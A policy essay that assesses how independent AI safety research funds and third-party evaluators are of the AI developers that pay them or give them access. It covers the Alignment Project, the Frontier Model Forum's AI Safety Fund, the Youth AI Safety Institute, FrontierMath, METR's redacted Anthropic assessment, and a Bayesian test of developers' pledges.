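The effect on the field may outlast any single paper. A fellowship passes on methods more directly than the grants in Holman and Bruner's simulation did, because the sponsor's own staff teach the newcomers. Anthropic's staff teach fellows to look for problems, so the bias is unlikely to be simply towards reassuring results. Fellows learn to provoke bad behaviour from a model in a laboratory, but they get less practice at measuring the harm a product already does to its users, which would require records that the company doesn't share.

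## Pooled and government-run funds that AI developers pay into

An AI developer can give money to a pooled fund instead of choosing its own grantees. The fund collects from several payers and selects the recipients. The developer then has less say over who gets a grant, and a researcher who embarrasses it does not depend on its money alone. Pooling helps much less if the payers manage the fund themselves or all dislike the same findings.

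### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the closest AI counterpart to the Health Effects Institute's joint funding by government and industry. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. The project funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control.

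Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first contributors, along with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British public research funders and several philanthropic funds. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute joined in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the new contributors brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million (21%) from OpenAI. The announcement gives no amounts for the other companies, so industry's total share could be much higher. Some of the support is in kind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would supply computing.

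The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to improve their proposals with an adviser from the fund before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required the final panel to be independent of these advisers, so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped write.

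OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. The timing makes this plausible, since applications closed in September 2025 and decisions were due in November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. The average project received about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 of the 60 projects. If the fund simply added the next 12 projects in the experts' ranking, OpenAI had no effect on which ones they were.

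The fund's rules give funders more power than OpenAI's statement suggests. The guidance lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. It does not specify how much a funder's score counts or whether a low score can lead to rejection. Anthropic and Amazon were already in the coalition when the first round opened, so they had this right whether or not they used it. The AI Security Institute's later account of how it chose the 60 projects mentions the expert reviewers and the board, but no scores from funders. The fund could easily remove the right to score applications if the companies don't need it.

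Transformer also reported that the advisory board included Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. Advising a fund is different from voting on its grants, and LawZero would be a strong applicant to any fund. But the fund could remove doubt about conflicts of interest by publishing which advisers took part in which decisions.

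### How it differs from the Health Effects Institute

| Design point | Health Effects Institute | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Term of commitment | Five-year cycles since 1980 | One round so far |
| Review of finished work | A committee that had no part in choosing or supervising the study | The team that runs the fund |
| Publication | Researchers must report every analysis, and the institute publishes all results | Researchers send the fund a final report; the guidance sets no duty to publish |
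| Proprietary evidence | Seldom needed | Computing and API credits, with no promise of access to developers' internal evidence |
| Agenda | Harm from the sponsors' products | Ways to prevent harm from AI systems |

The AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A professor who hired staff with first-round money therefore can't count on more. One-off grants do give researchers less reason to please the payers, because there is no renewal to hope for. But a fund that runs only one round has little chance to earn trust as the Health Effects Institute did, through decades of reports.

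The fund pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. This protects public money but also lets the fund stop paying partway through a project that takes an unwelcome direction. When the project ends, the fund's team checks the final report against the agreed outcomes. Applicants must explain how they will share their findings, but failed methods for controlling AI systems could still go unpublished.

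The fund differs most in its agenda, which covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. In one project, economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should make a model's behaviour easier to predict. This research is useful, but it is unlikely to show that a company's current product hurts people.

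A few projects could still be awkward for developers. LawZero is building a system with as little capacity to act on its own as possible, while developers are selling AI agents that do more and more by themselves. If LawZero's approach works, it will strengthen the argument that developers chose a needlessly dangerous design. A finding that today's safety training fails on more capable models would also be unwelcome.

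OpenAI's announcement describes a division of labour in which developers do the research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders explore theory and new ideas. This would suit each side's strengths, but it leaves the evidence about frontier models with the companies that sell them.

The Alignment Project also lacks the conflict between sponsors that helps to protect the Health Effects Institute. The AI Security Institute does not regulate AI developers, and when it recruits, it advertises "priority access to top models" and senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It can criticize the companies, but it needs their cooperation for its own tests. The institute and the companies have little reason to disagree about the fund's current projects, since both want methods that make AI safer. They would have more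 reason to disagree if the fund began to study whether particular products were safe enough to sell.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In October 2023 they helped create its AI Safety Fund, which has raised more than $10 million. The fund's philanthropic donors are Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund independently at first.

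The fund made its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached, for work on new ways to test models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* promised to make the results public and limited grants to research on deployed models. Developers therefore did not have to share unreleased models, but the fund would not pay anyone to look for hazards before release.

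For its second round, the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025. They were chosen from more than 100 proposals and received over $5 million in total. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or secretly pursue aims of their own. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. The other recipients are the California Institute of Technology, the Institute for Decentralized AI, Faculty AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, Nemesys Insights, the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto.

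Several of these projects could produce results that count against a developer. If SecureBio found that a commercially available model could carry out most of the steps in an attack, governments would have a reason to restrict it. By this measure, the smaller fund's research agenda scrutinizes developers more closely than the Alignment Project's does.

The fund is less independent of the companies that pay into it, though. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since. Previously, a company that wanted a proposal rejected would have had to persuade an outside administrator. Now the people in charge work for an organisation that the paying companies founded. This lowers the fund's grade for selection to "dependent", even if the Forum's staff make every decision on merit.

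The change happened because Meridian closed, and there is no sign that the companies pushed it out. Meridian was also still in charge when the second round's calls went out. The Forum says the 11 grantees were chosen through "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers, so it is unclear how much of the selection Meridian had completed. The projects do not suggest that anyone removed the difficult subjects.

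Future grants may give researchers less freedom. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. The narrower the brief, the more the developers' own organisation decides what to study. Narrow projects may still be the best use of a small balance, and the developers' staff probably know where the bottlenecks are. The Forum could restore some independence by hiring another outside administrator or publishing the names and votes of an independent panel.

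### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The clearest example of a developer-funded body criticising its funder comes from outside these grant programmes. In May 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test the AI products that children use. The institute's industry-related funders are Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its philanthropic funders include the Walton Family Foundation. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) put the institute's budget at $20 million a year, but its list of funders does not show how much each gives.

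Common Sense Media (2026) said the institute would have sole responsibility for its standards and tests, and complete editorial independence. Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on its board of advisers. The institute compares its work to crash-test ratings for cars, which is a little flattering because the best-known American ratings come from the government and from a body that insurers fund. Insurers save money when a test exposes a dangerous car, but an AI developer may lose customers if a test shows that its chatbot is dangerous.

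The institute soon had a chance to use its independence when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and psychiatrists and a paediatrician reviewed the answers, according to KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute*. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for all children under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

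The report found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but missed more than one in four cases in which a teenager should have been referred to crisis support. When testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parent received no alert.

OpenAI disputed the findings. Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that the company said much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depended on an account's history. OpenAI's explanation also fits this result, since those older accounts had plenty of time to link. Testing new accounts a few days after linking them would help to separate the two explanations.

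OpenAI also said its own larger-scale data showed that ChatGPT was displaying hotline details to under-18s more often. Outsiders cannot check this increase without OpenAI's records, and it does not show how many teenagers in crisis the chatbot still missed. The institute can test a consumer product through ordinary accounts and publish whatever it finds, but it can't see how the safeguards perform across millions of real conversations.

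Even if OpenAI is right about the alerts, the episode is strong evidence that the institute is willing to upset a funder. Anthropic's fellows have published unflattering results, but their best-known ones applied to several developers. Here the institute singled out one funder's product and asked the company to give up a large group of users. The Youth AI Safety Institute gave the same "Unacceptable Risk" rating to the AI search features of Google, which is not on its list of funders. Anthropic's Claude got the best of the earlier Common Sense Media ratings that Hendrix lists, "moderate risk", but a handful of ratings cannot show whether funding influenced that result.

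Critics have worried more about the parent organisation's politics. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two campaign groups warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and define harm too narrowly. John Bennett, who leads one of the groups, objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without its usual allies. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country.

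The joint campaign did not prevent the harsh rating nine months later, but it gave the parent organisation a second reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A rule about editorial independence does not remove that reason. Bruce Reed, who heads Common Sense Media's AI work, told Hendrix that the institute would provide evidence and leave advocacy to the parent organisation. The institute's call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT blurred that division, whereas the Health Effects Institute does no advocacy. But a rating without a recommendation would be much less useful from a body that advises parents.

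A month after the rating, OpenAI pledged $2 million to a separate research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams control their conclusions and publish negative and inconclusive findings. OpenAI has therefore accepted a kind of publication promise for this network that the public terms of its fellowship do not include.

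### Grades on the six control points

| Control point | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund since June 2025 | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Partial for OpenAI, at 21%; unknown for the other companies | Unknown: the companies' share is not public | Unknown: funders' shares are not public |
| **Agenda** | Independent of developers: a government body sets the priorities | Partial: the payers' industry body names the topics | Independent |
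| **Selection** | Partial: funders may score applications | Dependent: the payers' industry body runs the fund | Independent: the institute uses its own staff and partners |
| **Access** | Independent for theory, dependent for work on developers' models | Dependent for work on developers' models | Independent for tests with ordinary accounts, dependent for company records |
| **Publication** | Unknown | Unknown, though the first round promised public results | Independent |
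| **Careers** | Unknown | Unknown | Partial for advisers, unknown for staff |

### The AI Assessment Fund proposal

All three bodies depend on companies choosing to give. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a more regular way to fund third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models. Many are small, and a developer that hires one directly can stop hiring it after an unfavourable report. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

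Under the plan, each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set standards for evaluators, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

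The leading companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay about $9.5 million to $50 million a year. Even the smallest payment would nearly match the total the AI Safety Fund has reported raising. Five companies would supply roughly $50 million to $250 million a year, and the total would grow automatically as they built more data centres. Koivula and Tlaie note that each company would pay about as much as large American companies pay their auditors, so the cost alone is a poor reason to refuse.

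However, capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company generally records the rent as an operating cost, so it could train a frontier model and owe very little. The cloud company would have large capital costs but would use the same buildings for many other customers, so somebody would have to decide what share of those costs counted as AI development. A charge on the total cost of the computing used to train and run models would be harder to avoid, although the fund would need confidential figures to check the amount owed.

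The plan is also voluntary. A company that expected a bad assessment could leave the fund, leaving its competitors to pay for scrutiny that it escaped. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that undergo assessments, and that liability laws will make those discounts worth having. Until then, the payment formula would not keep a reluctant company in the fund. Britain's gambling levy avoids this problem because it is required by law, but it gives the government more control.

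Koivula and Tlaie proposed that the Frontier Model Forum seed the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cited Meridian's management as a precedent for independence. The choice of host now looks worse, because Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published and the Forum kept the management for itself. A new fund would need rules that require an outside administrator and specify who appoints a replacement if that administrator closes.

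Choosing an evaluator also does not give it access to the model. Koivula and Tlaie say that access must be sufficient and suggest secure facilities that would protect trade secrets, but the company would still control what it put in them. Pooling also does not protect findings that every payer dislikes. A company's rivals might welcome a report that its model was unusually dangerous. But if the evaluator concluded that nobody could yet test such models well enough to release them safely, every company paying into the fund would have a reason to prefer a different evaluator. Board members from government or philanthropy would help if the companies could not outvote them.

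## Evaluators that limit or refuse developers' money

Several third-party evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and refuse or limit money from AI developers. This protects them if a developer threatens to stop paying, but not if it withholds access, because much of the evidence they want to study belongs to the company.

### Funding rules

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and the European AI Office pays it for some technical advice. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to donations from AI developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that a frontier company's employee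 makes or directs.

METR does accept free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. It calls the amount significant but doesn't state its monetary value, and it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the earlier appeal, METR listed free model access among its conflicting incentives.

Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI models, allows more. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it take money from developers, including payment for evaluations, unless the funder wants editorial control or wants to rule out a line of research. The policy also requires it to publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings, and none came from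 the companies themselves. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

38% of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked for two of the companies it might evaluate. Employees who give away their own savings are not acting for the company, and some of these donors presumably give because they worry about what their employer is building. But employees of AI developers often own shares in them, and a damaging report could lower the value of those shares. If a report cut the value of Anthropic's shares by 20% and its employees reduced their gifts in proportion, Transluce would lose about 6% of its revenue. If the report instead annoyed half of those donors so much that they stopped giving, Transluce would lose 16%. Its revenue therefore probably depends more on the donors' goodwill than on the share price.

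Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic a month before donating, with a large shareholding, would not appear in the 32%. METR's stated ban also covers employees but does not mention former employees or outside investors.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also tests the safety of AI models, has several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists four main supporters from philanthropy and academia for 2025, plus the AI Safety Fund. If FAR.AI received an average grant from that fund's second round, the grant was about 1.5% of the $30 million, which FAR.AI could easily afford to lose.

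Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which did not yet exist for this work. Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

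### FrontierMath

When an evaluator takes a developer's money, other people need to know early enough to act on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, learned this from FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models could solve less than 2% of the problems. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

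OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. It commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and most of the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a LessWrong post summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised paper around the time of the o3 announcement, but the funding became widely known only in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, as Fortune (2025) reported. Mathematicians who did not want to help OpenAI could no longer decline by then, because they had already written the problems.

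Epoch and OpenAI share the blame for the delay in disclosing OpenAI's funding. Under their contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the funder. Epoch asked before FrontierMath's November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the group should have negotiated harder. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them were not told.

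The secrecy also made the o3 score harder to trust. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported it accurately but could not vouch for it until Epoch ran its own test, according to The Decoder. Epoch began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would average 12 or 13 correct answers and usually get between about 7 and 18. A model that can solve only 2% would average about one. The test could therefore expose a wildly inflated score but could not reliably distinguish 25% from 20%.

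Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. It did not stop taking OpenAI's money, and had already accepted a further commission for harder problems. It also kept the right to publish results for any model. That right would have counted in Epoch's favor in an assessment of its independence, but a secrecy clause can prevent such an assessment because outsiders do not know there is a sponsor to ask about.

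### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard meant to set common rules for evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Under AEF-1, the company that supplies a model must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation. An accompanying checklist shows readers how an evaluator answered each point. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

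In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outside teams that work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set out five conditions for making this work credible. Embedded evaluators should control their own text and have no other significant business with the company. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They should also have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

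The number of signatories grew from more than 100 to more than 200. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of Transluce and FAR.AI also signed, and their organisations could gain work and influence from embedding. Most of the conditions would be sensible for an auditor in any industry, so this possible gain does not make them wrong.

Anthropic announced the Accenture deal on the day the letter appeared. The deal does not meet the letter's first condition, because Accenture is a major customer. The evaluator's income also still comes from the company it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie proposed an assessment fund to solve this problem.

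The letter is weaker on redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication. It would let a company redact for a limited time to protect critical interests in intellectual property, security, public safety, individual privacy or customers' information. Much of what an AI developer knows about training models is valuable intellectual property, so a company could remove much of the evidence and still claim to meet this condition.

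### Shared donors, staff and boards

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members are much closer to the AI industry than their funding rules suggest. Bak-Coleman, who also led the studies of industry ties in social media research, traced links between the members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bak-Coleman found a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

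Bak-Coleman addresses whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators and does not claim that these ties changed any finding. The test, borrowed from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. As an analogy, Bak-Coleman describes oil companies whose investors fund a charity, and an environmental inspector that depends on the charity's grants.

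The charities' donors are the hardest part of this to assess. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both METR and FAR.AI. An investor with a large stake in a developer has a conflict of interest when paying people to evaluate it, even if the investor wants the evaluators to be tough. But many such donors fund safety work because they think AI could be catastrophic, and they are unlikely to be paying for scrutiny of a developer to protect their investment in it.

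Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. After such a transfer, the donor no longer gains personally when the shares rise. But if the charity keeps the shares, it has more to give when the company does well, and its grantees may include the company's evaluators. Selling the shares would remove the problem. If the charity doesn't sell, evaluators could publish their large donors' stakes, much as Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from employees.

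Staff overlap has a more practical defence. METR argued in its earlier appeal that it needs people at the forefront of safety research and competes with AI companies to hire them. An evaluator that rejected everyone who had worked at a developer would lose many of the people who know where a developer's claims are likely to be weak.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it, used to advise it or have a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does nothing about an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and lets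 donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator on the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks separately, which the standard did not require. A less forthcoming organization could complete the same checklist honestly without revealing such talks.

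Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist should have listed Cunningham's former job but did not. Cunningham had reportedly left partly because OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy. A former employee may be biased for or against an old employer, and disclosure lets readers consider both possibilities.

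Bak-Coleman's case about competitors is less clear. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not automatically bar the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so Goodfire has had financial dealings with both rivals.

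Gyges (2026) also raises personal ties in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, the research centre that hosts Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Those rules are a fair standard to aim for, but financial auditing is a large profession in which many people have never met the client, while the community that can evaluate frontier models is still small.

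### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR was receiving no payment from Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

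Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report gives the estimate but discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of why one company's research has sped up would help its rivals do the same, and faster progress is one of the dangers the assessment was meant to measure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already said that some safety information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the missing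 passages.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned in September that the science of losing control of AI is too young for the public to rely on evaluators' private judgement (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but no such rules exist for most of these risks.

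METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator without access to the private version could not have found this difference, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

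The terms varied a good deal between evaluations in 2026.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | The company's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first Frontier Risk Report (May) | Internal models and private evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Companies approved which private evidence appeared, but had no editorial control |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
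| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed (November) | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Anthropic could redact private information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI (agreed in November) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

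The details of the first two come from Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have blocked entirely, but removed a great deal from the later assessment, most likely because METR had seen far more by then. An evaluator with little access learns few secrets that a company needs to redact, so a report without redactions may reflect a shallow investigation.

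Anthropic's newer terms are better on paper. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and that it cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require some redactions, and the METR team uses its equipment and office space, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's definition of an independent evaluator excludes any that depends on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that definition, leaving aside the tokens, but it could not do this work without Anthropic's desks, computers and permission. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw that permission at any time.

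METR's refusal of payment improves only the first of the six control points. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so selection is "dependent", and so is access. Publication is at best "partial", because Anthropic cannot block the conclusions but can remove the evidence for them. The careers grade is "dependent" for one member of the team because of the job talks.

Apollo Research has negotiated a further protection at OpenAI, where six of its staff will work for four months and publish two reports. They can publish what they learn from conversations with employees only if they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which could keep inconvenient remarks out of the reports. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which makes refusing more embarrassing for OpenAI.

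## What a pass or a fail says about the pledge

The six grades describe a company's funding arrangement but not its intentions. A stalling company sometimes gives up control, and a sincere one sometimes keeps it. The grades are still evidence about motive, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often each kind of company would get a given result.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Suppose there are only two kinds of company. A good-faith firm will act on what the research finds, and a delaying firm wants the research mainly as a reason to wait. Suppose also that an arrangement passes if none of its six grades is "dependent". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then takes this form:

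odds of good faith after the result = odds before × (share of good-faith firms with that result ÷ share of delaying firms with that result)

If 60% of good-faith firms and 20% of delaying firms would pass, a pass triples the odds that a firm is acting in good faith. Someone who began at even odds would move to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. A fail halves the odds, because 40% of good-faith firms and 80% of delaying firms would fail, so the same person would move to 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

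A person's prior belief about the pledge matters as much as the test result. Someone who remembers the tobacco companies and thinks only one pledge in five is sincere starts at odds of 1 to 4. A pass raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so they can accept that the arrangement is sound and still reasonably doubt the company.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Measuring them would require knowing many companies' motives, which usually come out only in court, if at all. It is easier to say what would change the percentages.

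| Situation | Good-faith firms that pass | Delaying firms that pass | Even odds after a pass | Even odds after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Passing becomes cheap | 60% | 50% | 6 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Secrecy makes passing hard for everyone | 15% | 5% | 3 to 1 | about 9 to 10 |
| The law requires an arm's-length fund | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | No firm fails |

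Passing carries little risk for a company that can confine the research to subjects that do not threaten it. When journalists and regulators praise companies that pass, a public relations department will recommend an arm's-length grant whatever the company intends, so the test would probably get weaker if it became well known.

When secrecy keeps most companies from handing over control, whether or not they mean their pledge, a pass is still strong evidence that a company means it, but a fail is only weak evidence that it doesn't. AI developers may be close to this situation for research on unreleased models, though not for research that anyone can do through an ordinary account.

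A company that will not release its grant agreement neither passes nor fails the test. Its refusal still counts against it if delaying firms refuse more often than good-faith firms do.

### False passes

A firm that wants to delay can pass the test without cheating by funding independent research on questions whose answers will come late or cannot hurt it. The Council for Tobacco Research did this with many of its ordinary grants.

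OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project shows how hard such a case is to interpret. The fund supports work in fields such as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI argues that today's leading methods may not scale, so somebody should pursue foundational ideas that would still matter if those methods failed. This is a good reason, and a sincere company could well act on it. But a company that was stalling would be just as willing to fund this work, because a theorem about cooperation is unlikely to disrupt sales of its current models. The grant would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it also paid for research on the harms of ChatGPT.

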